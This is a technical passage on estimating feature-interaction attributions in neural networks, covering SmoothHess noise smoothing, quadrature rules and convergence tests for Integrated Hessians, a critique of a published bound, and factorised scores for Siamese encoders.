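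The noise scale σ transfers between networks far better than the sharpness b does. Torop and colleagues tuned both parameters on validation images for a radius r of 0.25. The best b for the class logit was 400 on their MNIST network and 11.5 on their CIFAR10 network. The best σ was three quarters of r/√d on both networks, where d is the number of input dimensions, and also in their 16 other settings, though they tried only three values of σ.

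The covariance can also set a different amount of noise for each feature, as it should when features have different scales, such as age in years and a blood measurement. It can concentrate the noise along a few chosen directions and leave the output almost unsmoothed along the others.

The four-quadrant network from the previous section shows the difference. SoftPlus gave its average interaction of 2.5 only over a narrow range of b. When noise $\xi$ is added at the origin, the target $Kx_1x_2$ has slope $K\xi_1$ in $x_2$, so each draw contributes $K\xi_1^2/\sigma^2$ to the entry for the pair. The noise reaches all four quadrants equally often, so the average is 2.5 at any noise level. The trained network gave about 2.5 for σ² from roughly 0.003 up to 1, the largest value tested. Below that range, the estimate reflected small irregularities in the network's fit.

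A second toy example has interactions that change with distance from the origin. The target is $\tfrac12x_1^2+x_1x_2$ within 0.6 of the origin, $x_1x_2$ from there to 1.2, and $-5x_1x_2$ beyond that. With little noise, SmoothHess at the origin gave about 1 for both the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the curvature in $x_1$. As the noise grew, the curvature fell towards 0 first, and then the interaction moved towards −5. The SoftPlus Hessian did not follow this pattern for any range of b. The target has jumps that a network cannot fit exactly, so the true answers are only approximate.

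This example also shows why σ has to be reported with any published score. The same pair at the same input has a positive interaction at one value of σ and a negative interaction at another, and both are correct.

### The number of draws

Torop and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error of the whole matrix. The error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − γ if

$$n \ge \frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}\left(C\sqrt d+\sqrt{\tfrac1c\log\tfrac4\gamma}\right)^2$$

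The full statement has two pairs of constants C and c, one for positive and one for negative curvature, and uses the larger result. Halving the error requires four times as many draws, and for large d the number of draws grows at least in proportion to d. Requiring a higher probability of success adds few draws. But the constants depend on the network and the covariance, and the theorem gives no values for them, so an analyst cannot use it to calculate how many draws are needed.

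If f is linear with slope 1 in two features, their interaction is zero, but each unmirrored draw adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.71/σ. At σ = 0.009, the estimate is still off by about 0.8 after 10,000 draws. Mirrored draws give exactly zero from the first pair, so there is little reason not to use them.

Mirroring does not remove the error caused by other interactions, because the slope in feature j changes with the noise in every feature that interacts with it, not only feature i. For a function with a constant Hessian, the standard deviation of one mirrored pair's contribution to an entry is about the length of column j of the Hessian. If a feature interacts equally with 1,000 others, its column is about 32 times as long as any one interaction, and measuring each interaction to within 10% takes on the order of 100,000 mirrored pairs. If a single interaction makes up half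 of the column's length, about 500 pairs give the same accuracy. The noise method is much better at finding a few dominant interactions than at measuring many weak ones.

### Tests on image classifiers

The main experiment compares SmoothHess with SoftPlus on the test from the previous section, which measures how well a quadratic approximation predicts the network's output near an image. Torop and colleagues trained five-layer networks on MNIST and FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10. They tested 200 images each from MNIST and FMNIST and 100 from CIFAR10, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, for both the predicted class's logit and a neuron inside the network. SmoothHess combined with SmoothGrad had the lowest mean squared error in all 18 combinations, and also did best for the logits of a larger network, ResNet-101. The table gives the errors for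 the logit at radius 1.

| Network | SmoothGrad alone | SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | SmoothGrad and SmoothHess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five layers | 0.00039 | 0.000081 | 0.000067 |
| FMNIST, five layers | 0.00026 | 0.000065 | 0.000043 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-101 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.0069 |

SmoothHess is only modestly better than a well-tuned SoftPlus on the small networks. The gap is wider on the deeper networks, but its size on ResNet-18 is uncertain because the errors varied so much between images (mean 0.12, standard deviation 0.43).

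The test also favours SmoothHess by design. Apart from its constant term, the quadratic built from SmoothGrad and SmoothHess minimises the squared error weighted by the noise density, so matching the noise to the test radius gives nearly the best possible quadratic. The results show that the estimator works in practice and that SoftPlus describes the neighbourhood less accurately, but they do not show that SmoothHess would rank feature pairs better in a test like the one Janizek and colleagues ran. The paper does not report how many noise draws each estimate used, so it is hard to judge how much computation the method needs.

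In a second experiment, the researchers used the same quadratics to find small changes to an image that would make the network misclassify it. They attacked 400 images each from MNIST and FMNIST and 200 from CIFAR10. With changes of size 0.4 on CIFAR10, accuracy fell to 15.0% using SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together, 23.5% using the SoftPlus gradient and Hessian, and 34.0% using the plain gradient. But SmoothGrad alone lowered accuracy to 17.0%, and at size 1 it lowered accuracy to 0%, compared with 4.5% when SmoothHess was added. Most of the benefit came from averaging the gradient, so these attacks are weak evidence about interactions.

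The paper's real-world example is spirometry, a lung test in which a patient breathes out into a measuring device. Torop and colleagues took 8,721 exhalations from the UK Biobank that the device had flagged for coughing, and trained a ten-block convolutional network to predict the volume a patient can breathe out in one second. Each exhalation curve had 300 features, which they grouped into half-second intervals. In a patient who coughed early, the first half second interacted most strongly with the plateau that the cough caused. In another, who did not cough in the first four seconds, the strongest interactions were with small fluctuations later.

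Two patients are too few to validate a method. A comparison of two networks is more informative, because the range of their interactions can be predicted from their design. Interactions stayed between nearby times in a network whose filters covered 20 time steps, while filters covering 200 steps produced long-range interactions.

### Later interaction methods

Two later methods that use Hessians smooth the activation instead. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) uses SoftPlus and mentions SmoothHess only as a component that could replace it. *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for groups of interacting pixels in images, replaces ReLU with a different function because SoftPlus gave noisier explanations. As printed, that function's slope is

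$$h(z) = \begin{cases}1+\dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z<0\\[2ex] \dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z\ge 0\end{cases}$$

with τ = 0.001. The slope rises from 0 to 1 as z approaches zero from below, drops back to 0 and rises to 1 again. Automatic differentiation ignores the drop and counts both rises, so the second derivative has an area of 2 where ReLU's kink has an area of 1. For a network with one hidden layer, this would double every interaction and leave the ranking intact. In deeper networks the effect is harder to predict.

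### From one input to a path

SmoothHess describes the neighbourhood of one input, so its entries need not add up to the output change from a baseline. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at the input (1, 1), the kink is 0.71 away. The SmoothHess entry for the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ is practically zero at σ = 0.1 and 0.21 at σ = 0.5. Integrated Hessians gives 0.173 when the kink is counted, because the path from the baseline crosses it.

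An analyst can combine the two methods by using the noise estimate as the Hessian at each path point. For this neuron, that gives a pair score of 0.171 at σ = 0.1. With the matching self terms, completeness holds again, but for the smoothed output, so the scores add up to $\bar f(x)-\bar f(x')$. As in Expected Hessians, the analyst can sample a random path point and a random noise vector together, which avoids a full set of noise draws at every path point. Each draw requires one gradient, or two with mirroring.

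The full matrix is still a problem for large inputs, because the memory needed to store it and the time needed to compute the outer products are both proportional to d². Torop and colleagues note that an ImageNet photograph has about ten billion feature pairs, and they suggest estimating only the matrix's main eigenvectors. Where the features are groups, such as image regions or tokens, the code can instead add up each group's contributions within every draw, without storing the full matrix.

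### Noise on token embeddings

Most language models use smooth activations, so their Hessians can be computed without adding noise. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* differentiates such models directly. It multiplies the Hessian by random vectors to estimate the size of each token's block, but it does not add these vectors to the input, so they do not smooth the output.

Noise could still be useful for a transformer with ReLU layers, or for one whose software cannot compute second derivatives. But while a photograph with a little noise added is still a photograph, adding noise to a token's embedding produces a vector that is not the embedding of any token. Adding more noise does not turn it into another word either. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of 4,096 entries, equal in length and at right angles, and the noise is as large as the embedding itself. The halfway point between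 the tokens is then about 45 standard deviations away, so a random draw will essentially never end up closer to the second token. SmoothHess on embeddings therefore measures how the model responds to disturbances that never occur in text, so its results may be a poor guide to how two words interact.

Path points lie between a neutral embedding and a real one, though they are not real tokens either. The noise can be restricted to the same lines. The code draws one number $r_i$ for each token, instead of 4,096, and shifts token i by $r_i\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is its change from the baseline. Each draw then contributes $(r_i/\sigma^2)\,(g\cdot\delta_j)$ to the score for tokens i and j, where g is the gradient at the shifted input. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this cuts the noise from 4,096,000 dimensions to 1,000. With a σ of 0.1, the shifts are about a tenth of the distance to the baseline.

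Whether the method is practical depends on the number of draws. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the 0.26 seconds per gradient in the earlier budget, 500 mirrored pairs take a little over four minutes, which is enough to find interactions that dominate their rows. Finding many equally weak interactions takes 100,000 pairs, or about 14 hours for a single input. Exact Hessian-vector products for all 1,000 tokens take 9 to 17 minutes, so they are the better choice when the model is smooth and the software supports them.

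Mixture-of-experts models need a different formula, because the proof for ReLU networks does not cover the jumps caused by expert routing. An intermediate step of that proof uses only outputs:

$$\nabla^2\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\xi\xi^{\mathsf T}-\Sigma\bigr)\Sigma^{-1}f(x+\xi)\right]$$

This version counts jumps as well as kinks and needs only forward passes. However, it divides by σ twice, so its sampling error grows much faster as the noise shrinks. Subtracting f(x) from every output leaves the average unchanged and removes much of that error.

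## Approximating the integral and testing convergence

Integrated Hessians is defined by an integral over the path, which the code has to replace with a sum over a finite number of points. Janizek and colleagues return to the double integral and take equally spaced values of both variables, α = ℓ/k and β = p/m:

$$\hat\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\,\frac{1}{km}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\frac{\ell}{k}\,\frac{p}{m}\;\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\Bigl(x'+\frac{\ell}{k}\frac{p}{m}(x-x')\Bigr)$$

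The numbers of steps k and m are usually equal, so the total number of points is a perfect square. Self terms need a second sum of the same kind for their first-derivative part.

### Testing the formula on a product

For $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact pair score is 1/4. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the double sum equals the average α times the average β. With ten steps in each direction, α and β each take the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, which average 0.55 instead of 0.5. The estimated pair score is therefore 0.55² = 0.3025, which is 21% too high. A 7-by-7 grid gives 0.327 and a 16-by-16 grid gives 0.282. Getting within 1% takes 201 steps in each direction, or more than 40,000 points.

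The formula makes every term too large because it evaluates each step at its far end, where α and β are largest. Moving each value of α and β back by half a step, to 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, brings the average to 0.5 and the pair score to exactly 0.25.

On other functions the bias depends on where the curvature lies. With k steps in each direction, the error in a pair score is approximately

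$$\frac1k\,(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1 t\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

The factor t gives the most influence to curvature near the real input, where the correct weight t(−ln t) is close to zero.

Adding up the errors of all the scores, including the self terms, gives a much simpler expression. If g(t) is the output along the path, the total is approximately

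$$\frac{g'(1)-g'(0)}{k}$$

For the product, the slope g′ rises from 0 to 2, so ten steps should make the sum of scores about 0.2 too high. The actual excess is 0.21. But if the output is flat at both ends of the path, this error almost disappears, no matter how wrong the individual scores are.

A classifier's probability often rises in an S-shape between the baseline and the input. The function $f = 3u^2-2u^3$ with $u = (x_1+x_2)/2$ does this, rising from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and flat at both. Its exact pair score is 1/24 (0.0417). A 16-by-16 grid gives 0.0232, which is 44% too low, but the scores add up to 0.986 instead of 1, a completeness gap of only 1.4%. On a 10-by-10 grid, the pair score is 78% too low, but the gap is only 3.8%.

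Results from such a grid can be partly corrected without new evaluations if the code stored the values at each point. A 16-by-16 grid contains the 8-by-8 grid, which uses every second value of α and β. The leading error is proportional to 1/k, so doubling the fine grid's result and subtracting the coarse grid's result removes the leading error. For the product, this gives 2 × 0.2822 − 0.3164 = 0.248.

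Evaluating every pair in the grid separately also wastes time, because it computes the same second derivatives more than once. The pairs (0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), for example, lead to the same path point, and the 256 pairs in a 16-by-16 grid give only 97 different points.

### Checking the released software

The PyPI page for *Path Explain*, the package Janizek and colleagues released, gives an example for DistilBERT that uses 256 samples with random sampling switched off. The example processes one path point at a time because the Hessian is large. It sets the number of points but not the rule for placing them, so the package may not follow the printed formula.

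Two functions with known answers are enough to distinguish the likely rules. The table gives the pair scores for baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and 256 points.

| Values of α and β | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| 1/16 to 1, as printed | 0.282 | 0.267 |
| 16 equally weighted values from 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.237 |
| Centres of 16 steps | 0.250 | 0.222 |

The product alone would not be a sufficient test, because a grid that includes both 0 and 1 also gives the right result. A sample count that is not a perfect square needs its own test. For such counts, Janizek and colleagues describe generating a larger square grid, sorting its points and picking the desired number by index, so the result depends on which points the code picks.

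### Rules for a single row of points

The one-dimensional form of the score, with weight t(−ln t), does not need a grid. The midpoint rule divides the path into n equal steps and evaluates the integrand at the centre of each. With ten points, it gives 0.252 for the product, an error of 0.8%, and 0.0432 for the S-shaped function, which is 3.7% too high. Both errors are smaller than those of the published grid with 256 points.

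The trapezoid rule uses the ends of the steps instead of the centres. The weight is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so ten steps require only nine evaluations. The result for the product is 0.246.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses n points whose positions and weights make it exact for every polynomial up to degree 2n − 1. The integral's weight function contains a logarithm, so it is not a polynomial, but ten points still give 0.25002.

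A log-weighted Gauss rule builds the factor −ln t into its weights, so only the rest of the integrand has to resemble a polynomial. The two-point version uses t = 0.112 and t = 0.602, with weights of 0.719 and 0.281, and gives exact pair scores and self terms whenever f is a polynomial of degree four or less.

The last column of the table shows a harder case, the self term of the linear function $f = x_1$. Its exact value of 1 comes entirely from the first-derivative part, whose weight −ln t is infinite at the baseline.

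| Rule | Points | Pair score of $x_1x_2$ (exact: 0.25) | Self term of $x_1$ (exact: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grid | 100 | 0.3025 | 1 |
| Random α and β | 100 | 0.25 ± 0.022 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 0.2519 | 0.966 |
| Trapezoid | 9 | 0.2456 | Infinite weight at t = 0 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 10 | 0.25002 | 0.994 |
| Log-weighted Gauss | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

The error also shrinks at different rates under different rules. On a smooth function, doubling the number of midpoint or trapezoid points cuts the error in a pair score to a little over a quarter. Doubling the number of Gauss–Legendre points cuts it to about a sixteenth, until the error in the network's derivatives becomes the larger one. With the published grid, halving the error takes four times as many points.

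These rates hold only once the points are close enough together to follow the bends in the output. With fewer points, the Gauss rules have no advantage. In the middle of the path, Gauss–Legendre points are about one and a half times as far apart as the same number of evenly spaced ones, so they are more likely to miss a sharp bend there.

Reusing points matters when each one takes a Hessian-vector product per token. The trapezoid rule reuses all the old points when the number of steps doubles. The midpoint rule reuses none when the number of points doubles but all of them when it triples, because the centre of a step is also the centre of its middle third. A new Gauss rule reuses almost none. The trapezoid rule is therefore convenient for the pair scores in a long run whose length is uncertain, with a different method for the self terms.

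### The start of the path

Evenly spaced points handle the infinite weight at the baseline poorly. The midpoint rule's error in the self term of a linear function is about 0.35/n, so 50 points still leave it 0.7% too low. Substituting t = s² removes the infinity:

$$\int_0^1 (-\ln t)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt = \int_0^1 (-4s\ln s)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

with the derivative on the right taken at the path point t = s². The new weight is zero at both ends, and ten midpoints in s give 1.008 instead of 0.966.

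The substitution also moves points towards the baseline, which helps when a language model's baseline is all zeros. In the RMSNorm example from the section on activations, the normalised embedding reached 95% of its full length at t = 0.0095. The first of 50 midpoints evenly spaced in t is at t = 0.01, so the sum misses almost all of this change. If the midpoints are evenly spaced in s instead, five of them fall before t = 0.0095. Five points are still coarse for second derivatives, and using a baseline of ordinary length works better.

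Another way to get a self term is to subtract the feature's pair scores from its Integrated Gradients score. This avoids the infinite weight and needs no second derivative with respect to that feature alone. But the scores then add up correctly by construction, and any missed interaction ends up in the self term, so completeness can no longer be used to test the pair scores.

### Random points

Random sampling draws new values of α and β for every point. For the product, the standard deviation of the pair score with n points is 0.22/√n, or about 9% of the true value when n is 100. That is less than half the error of the published grid with the same number of points. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the grid's error is a bias, so repeating the calculation does not reveal it.

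Random draws are more accurate when the points are sampled in proportion to the weight t(−ln t). The square root of αβ, with α and β still uniform, has this distribution. The average mixed derivative at these points, divided by four, estimates the integral. If the Hessian is constant, even a single draw is exact. The first-derivative part of the self term needs separate draws or different weights, because its weight is −ln t.

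Random sampling is most useful for Expected Hessians, where differences between baselines usually cause more error than the spacing of points along the path. An analyst can divide the path into n equal steps, draw one random point in each and pair it with its own random baseline. This covers the path evenly without extra computation. The spread of the draws also gives an error estimate for each pair of features, but with one draw per step that estimate is usually too large because it ignores the benefit of the even spacing.

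### Adaptive points and adaptive paths

Sharp bends usually take up a small part of the path, so using closely spaced points everywhere wastes computation. A large change in the gradient between two neighbouring path points means that much of the curvature lies between them. In the earlier budget for Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 gradients take minutes, while the pair scores take hours. It therefore makes sense to compute the gradients first, divide the path into steps with roughly equal changes in gradient, and compute the second derivatives at the centres of those steps. Each point's weight has to be the area under t(−ln t) over its own step, or the uneven spacing will bias the result.

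This procedure changes the points but not the integral. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) changes the path itself. At each stage, the method moves the features with the smallest absolute partial derivatives, to accumulate less gradient from nearby inputs with very high or very low predictions. Its attributions can differ from those of the straight path even when both are computed exactly, so it is not a more accurate way to compute the same score. The formulas for Integrated Hessians assume a straight line, so they would not apply to it.

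### How many points people use

Janizek and colleagues recommend about 50 points for most problems and fewer than 300 for any, judging by whether the scores approximately satisfy completeness. They used 256 for DistilBERT.

If "50 points" means the printed grid, there are only seven steps in each direction, and the pair score of a simple product would be 31% too high. With 289 points, the largest square grid below 300, it would still be 12% too high. The guidance may still be right about the gap, because the endpoint errors nearly cancel in the sum when the output is flat at both ends. But the separate pair scores, which are the reason for doing the calculation, could still be inaccurate. With the midpoint rule, 50 points is a sensible starting point.

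Nguyen's measurements on OLMoE, described in the introduction, suggest that a language model can need far more points. Even with expert routing frozen, the completeness gap of Integrated Gradients was still 17% with 200 points. If the gap kept shrinking at the same rate as between 50 and 200 points, reaching 5% would take nearly 1,800. Pair scores on that model would probably need at least as many, because they use second derivatives, which are less smooth along the path than the first derivatives used by Integrated Gradients. Other language models may behave differently from this mixture-of-experts model, but the result is a reason to measure the gap on the model being studied before trusting a count from 2021.

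### How the sharpness b sets the spacing

When SoftPlus replaces ReLU in the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the neuron's curvature has a peak at t = 1/2 that is about 1.76/b wide at half its height, measured in t. With fifty steps, the sample points are 0.02 apart. The table compares the two evenly spaced rules with the exact integral.

| Sharpness b | Width of peak | Midpoint, 50 steps | Trapezoid, 50 steps | Exact pair score |
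|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 100 | 0.0176 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.173 |
| 1,000 | 0.00176 | 0.000 | 1.733 | 0.173 |

At b = 10, about nine points fall within the peak and both rules are accurate. At b = 100, the peak is slightly narrower than a step, and the rules are 14% off in opposite directions. At b = 1,000, the midpoints lie on either side of the peak and miss it completely. One of the trapezoid points falls exactly on the top, where the second derivative is 250, and the sum applies this height over a whole step, which makes the result ten times too large.

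A step in the gradient causes a much smaller error. TensorFlow's tutorial on Integrated Gradients uses a function that rises with x until x = 0.8 and is constant after that. Its slope drops from 1 to 0. Wherever the drop is, the midpoint rule's error is at most half the spacing between points, or 0.01 with 50 points.

For a single SoftPlus neuron, keeping the error from the spacing below about 1% requires the neuron's input to change by no more than 2.4/b from one path point to the next. If the input changes by Δz in total, the number of points needed is therefore

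$$n \approx 0.4\,b\,|\Delta z|$$

In the example, Δz is 2, so the integral needs about 80 points when b = 100 and about 800 when b = 1,000. A neuron whose input runs from −20 to 20 needs 160 points at b = 10. In a large network, the neurons' peaks are in different places, so some of their errors cancel in the total. The errors cancel less in an individual pair score that depends on only a few neurons.

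GELU bends about as gently as SoftPlus with b = 3.2. By the same estimate, a neuron whose input changes by 10 along the path needs only about a dozen points. When a GELU or SiLU transformer converges slowly, normalisation near a zero baseline or a sharp change in attention is a more likely cause than the activation function.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Janizek and colleagues offer a theorem in support of smoothing. For a one-layer network $f(x) = \mathrm{SoftPlus}_b(w\cdot x)$ with d features, it states that the number of points k needed for an error of at most ε is bounded by

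$$k \le O\!\left(\frac{d\,b^2}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The proof compares two sums over a grid. The right sum takes the second derivative at the far end of each step and the left sum at the near end. If the function only rises or only falls, the true integral lies between them, so their difference limits the error. With $h_{ij}$ for the second derivative, the journal's appendix arrives at

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2k-1}{k}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\,\bigl|h_{ij}(x)-h_{ij}(x')\bigr|$$

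The factor (2k − 1)/k is 1 for k = 1 and approaches 2 as k grows. The printed bound therefore gets slightly looser with more points and cannot show that any number of points is enough. The last line of the derivation also has k in the denominator where it should have the error ε.

The error in the factor is easier to trace in the 2020 preprint, where the equations are readable. Janizek and colleagues divide the right sum by k and the left sum by k², although each sum has k² terms. If both are divided by k², the sums differ only along the edges of the grid, and the factor becomes (2k − 1)/k², or about 2/k. This factor shrinks as k grows and leads to the bound in the theorem, but k is then the number of steps in each direction, so the grid has k² points, not k.

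Other gaps remain after this repair:

- The proof leaves out the weight αβ. The weighted integrand is zero at the baseline and can rise before it falls, so the right and left sums no longer have to enclose the integral.
- It assumes an all-zero baseline and a neuron with no offset. The peak in curvature then always lies at the baseline, where the correct weight is zero. It is easier to handle there than in the middle of the path.
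- It drops the size of the weights and the length of the path. But multiplying w by 10 sharpens the bend along the path as much as multiplying b by 10, so b alone does not determine the number of points.
- The bound covers one pair. Janizek and colleagues note that the sum of all scores brings in another factor of d², which the theorem leaves out.

The b² is also unnecessary. It comes from bounding the difference between the two second derivatives by their maximum rate of change. But SoftPlus's second derivative always lies between 0 and b/4, so the difference is at most $|w_iw_j|\,b/4$, which grows only linearly in b.

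For the one-dimensional midpoint rule, a short argument gives a bound that includes the weight and allows any offset and baseline. The rule's error is at most half a step times the integrand's total rise and fall. The second derivative rises by at most b/4 and falls by the same amount, and the weight t(−ln t) rises to 1/e and falls back to zero. With $a_i = w_i(x_i-x_i')$, the total rise and fall of the whole integrand is at most $|a_ia_j|\,b/e$, so

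$$\text{error} \le \frac{|a_ia_j|\,b}{2e\,n} \approx 0.18\,\frac{|a_ia_j|\,b}{n}$$

The number of points that guarantees a given error thus grows with b rather than b², and does not depend directly on the number of features. This is still a worst-case bound, and in the example with b = 100 it requires more than 10,000 points to guarantee an error of 0.0017 (1% of the pair score), although about 80 are enough in practice. Neither this bound nor a corrected Theorem 1 is a good basis for choosing n, and neither covers a network with more than one layer.

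### The experiments with five and ten layers

For deeper networks, Janizek and colleagues rely on an experiment with two randomly weighted networks, one with five hidden layers and one with ten, each layer with 50 neurons. They drew ten inputs with 100 normally distributed features each. Keeping the weights fixed, they computed Integrated Hessians with up to 200 points for b = 1, 5, 10 and 20, and measured the completeness gap as a fraction of the output.

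The gap shrank faster with smaller b in both networks. The paper describes the effect as even more dramatic in the deeper network, although that network's errors were smaller overall. Its plot goes up to 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the five-layer network.

This supports the claim that smoother networks need fewer points, but it gives little help in choosing how many to use. The networks were never trained, and training can create much sharper bends than random weights do. A smaller b also moves interactions into the self terms, as in the single-neuron example, and leaves less curvature to integrate. The experiment measured only the sum of the scores, which can converge before the pair scores do.

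### When to stop adding points

Software for Integrated Gradients often reports the completeness gap. A thread on PyTorch's forum, *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, shows a call that selects Gauss–Legendre points and returns the approximation error along with the scores. *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*, from Seldon's Python library for explaining models, includes a function that computes the same quantity, called the convergence delta. For pair scores, analysts may have to write the check themselves, but it needs only the sum of the matrix of scores and two runs of the model.

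After a SoftPlus replacement, the gap has to be calculated from the smoothed network's output. Dividing the gap by the output change makes it easy to interpret, but this fails when the change is close to zero, as in the exclusive-or example. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores works whether or not the change is close to zero.

A small gap is necessary but not sufficient for accurate scores, as the S-shaped function shows. Doubling the points catches that error, because the pair score triples from 0.009 to 0.027 when the grid goes from 10 to 20 steps in each direction. But doubling can miss errors that the gap detects. For the SoftPlus neuron at b = 1,000, the midpoint rule gives a pair score of practically zero with both 50 and 100 points, so the score appears to have converged. The error shows up in the 69% gap, since the scores add up to only 0.307 instead of 1.

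The row totals $R_i$ from the section on activations provide a more sensitive test. For the S-shaped function, $R_1$ is 0.083, but the 16-by-16 grid gives 0.046, a 44% error that is not visible in the completeness gap.

A practical procedure combines these tests on a few typical inputs and, for each, the rows of three or four tokens:

1. Run the code on $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$, and fix any error before using a real model.

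2. Compute Integrated Gradients with 50, 100, 200 and more points until its completeness gap is below about 1%. If this takes 1,000 points, 50 are unlikely to be enough for second derivatives. Keep the gradients, since they also give the row totals and show where the bends are.

3. Compute the chosen rows with 50 points and compare their second-derivative terms with the row totals. A difference of more than about 5% calls for more points or for moving the existing ones towards the bends.

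4. Double the number of points, or triple it with the midpoint rule, and compare the individual pair scores. Stop when the strongest pairs keep their signs and their order and none of them changes by more than about 5%. Weak pairs need an absolute limit instead, such as 1% of the largest score, because a relative change means little when a score is close to zero.

5. Repeat the last run with all the points shifted by a fraction of a step. A narrow peak that both earlier runs missed may show up here, and one that a point happened to hit will shrink or vanish.

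In the budget for Llama-3.1-8B, testing three tokens with 50, 100 and 200 points takes 1,050 Hessian-vector products, or 9 to 18 minutes. The full run for all 1,000 tokens can then use the number of points that passed the test. Since this run produces every row, it also allows a completeness check on each input, and any input with an unusually large gap needs a new run with more points.

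## Reducing the number of second derivatives

At 50 path points, the pair scores for a 1,000-token prompt take 50,000 Hessian-vector products, and many models need more points. Some models have a structure that makes second derivatives unnecessary. For the rest, an analyst can either compute selected rows of the score matrix or estimate the whole matrix using random vectors.

### Two inputs encoded separately

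Many search systems encode the query and the document separately before comparing them. One network turns x into a list of numbers, its embedding g(x), another turns y into h(y), and the output is their inner product:

$$f(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(y)$$

Siamese sentence encoders run the same network on both texts. CLIP models use one network for images and another for captions. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, show that interactions between a feature of x and a feature of y need only first derivatives in such a model. Differentiating once with respect to each input gives

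$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}=\sum_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}(x)\;\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}(y)$$

Every factor on the right is a first derivative and depends on only one of the two inputs. If x and y move along their own paths independently, the double integral splits into two single integrals. Each is an integrated Jacobian, a table of an encoder's first derivatives averaged along its path:

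$$J^g_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

with $J^h$ defined the same way for y. The score for feature i of x and feature j of y is then

$$A_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')\Bigl(\sum_k J^g_{ki}\,J^h_{kj}\Bigr)(y_j-y_j')$$

and the scores add up to a four-point difference with the whole inputs as its two features:

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=f(x,y)-f(x',y)-f(x,y')+f(x',y')$$

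Since the paths are independent, the integral weights all combinations of their points equally. For the product of two numbers that each go from 0 to 1, the pair therefore receives the full output change of 1, whereas Integrated Hessians assigns it 1/2. The method also works on ReLU encoders without replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, and on models with fused attention, because the code never differentiates twice.

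In return, the analyst gives up all scores for pairs within the same input. Take two short texts with one number per token, and let $g(x)=(x_1,\,x_1x_2)$ and $h(y)=(y_1,\,y_2)$, so that $f=x_1y_1+x_1x_2y_2$. With every token going from 0 to 1, the scores are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1/2\\ 0 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

They add up to 2, as they should. But the term $x_1x_2y_2$ depends on all three tokens, and the method divides it equally between the pairs $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$. If the tokens are "not", "good" and "bad", both "not" and "good" appear to match "bad", and the matrix has no entry for "not" with "good".

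### The cost in embedding dimensions and path points

Backpropagation computes a Jacobian one row at a time, so each path point takes one backward pass per embedding dimension. S-MPNet, the main sentence encoder in the 2023 experiments, has 768 dimensions, so 50 path points take 38,400 backward passes for each text. Without the factorisation, two independent paths of 50 points would form a grid of 2,500 points, each needing its own second derivatives.

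For short texts, forward mode takes less work. It can compute the Jacobian times $\delta_i$, the change in token i's embedding, in one calculation. Averaging this product over the path gives a vector $u_i$, the token's share of the text's embedding. If $v_j$ is the same quantity for token j of the other text, the score for the pair is $u_i\cdot v_j$. A sentence of 20 tokens needs 20 such derivatives per path point, or 1,000 for 50 points.

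The shares of one text do not depend on the other, so a search system can compute them once per document and reuse them for every query. They also add up to g(x) − g(x′), so we can check completeness in each of the 768 dimensions, which is much stricter than checking one total.

In one example from Möller and colleagues, the similarity was 0.82, and with 500 path points the scores summed to within 0.001 of that value. They computed these scores for the activations at layer nine of the encoder, not for the input embeddings. Across their test sentences, the average error at layer nine was 0.005 with 50 points, while reaching 0.002 at layer seven took 1,000 points. For earlier layers, the error had not begun to converge at 2,500 points. An equally deep encoder based on RoBERTa did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input.

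Starting at a later layer therefore saves a lot of computation, but it changes what the features are. By layer nine, attention has mixed information from the rest of the sentence into every position, so part of a score for "coffee" may be due to neighbouring words.

### Encoders that nobody has fine-tuned

The scores add up to the similarity itself only if the three terms that contain a baseline are zero. The 2023 method ensures this by subtracting the baseline's embedding from every other embedding. It also replaces cosine similarity with an inner product, because a zero vector cannot be scaled to unit length. These changes require fine-tuning. The best adjusted encoder had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the labels of a text-similarity benchmark, compared with 0.876 for the standard version. Both figures use cosine similarity. With the inner product, which is what the scores explain, the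 adjusted encoder's correlation was 0.826.

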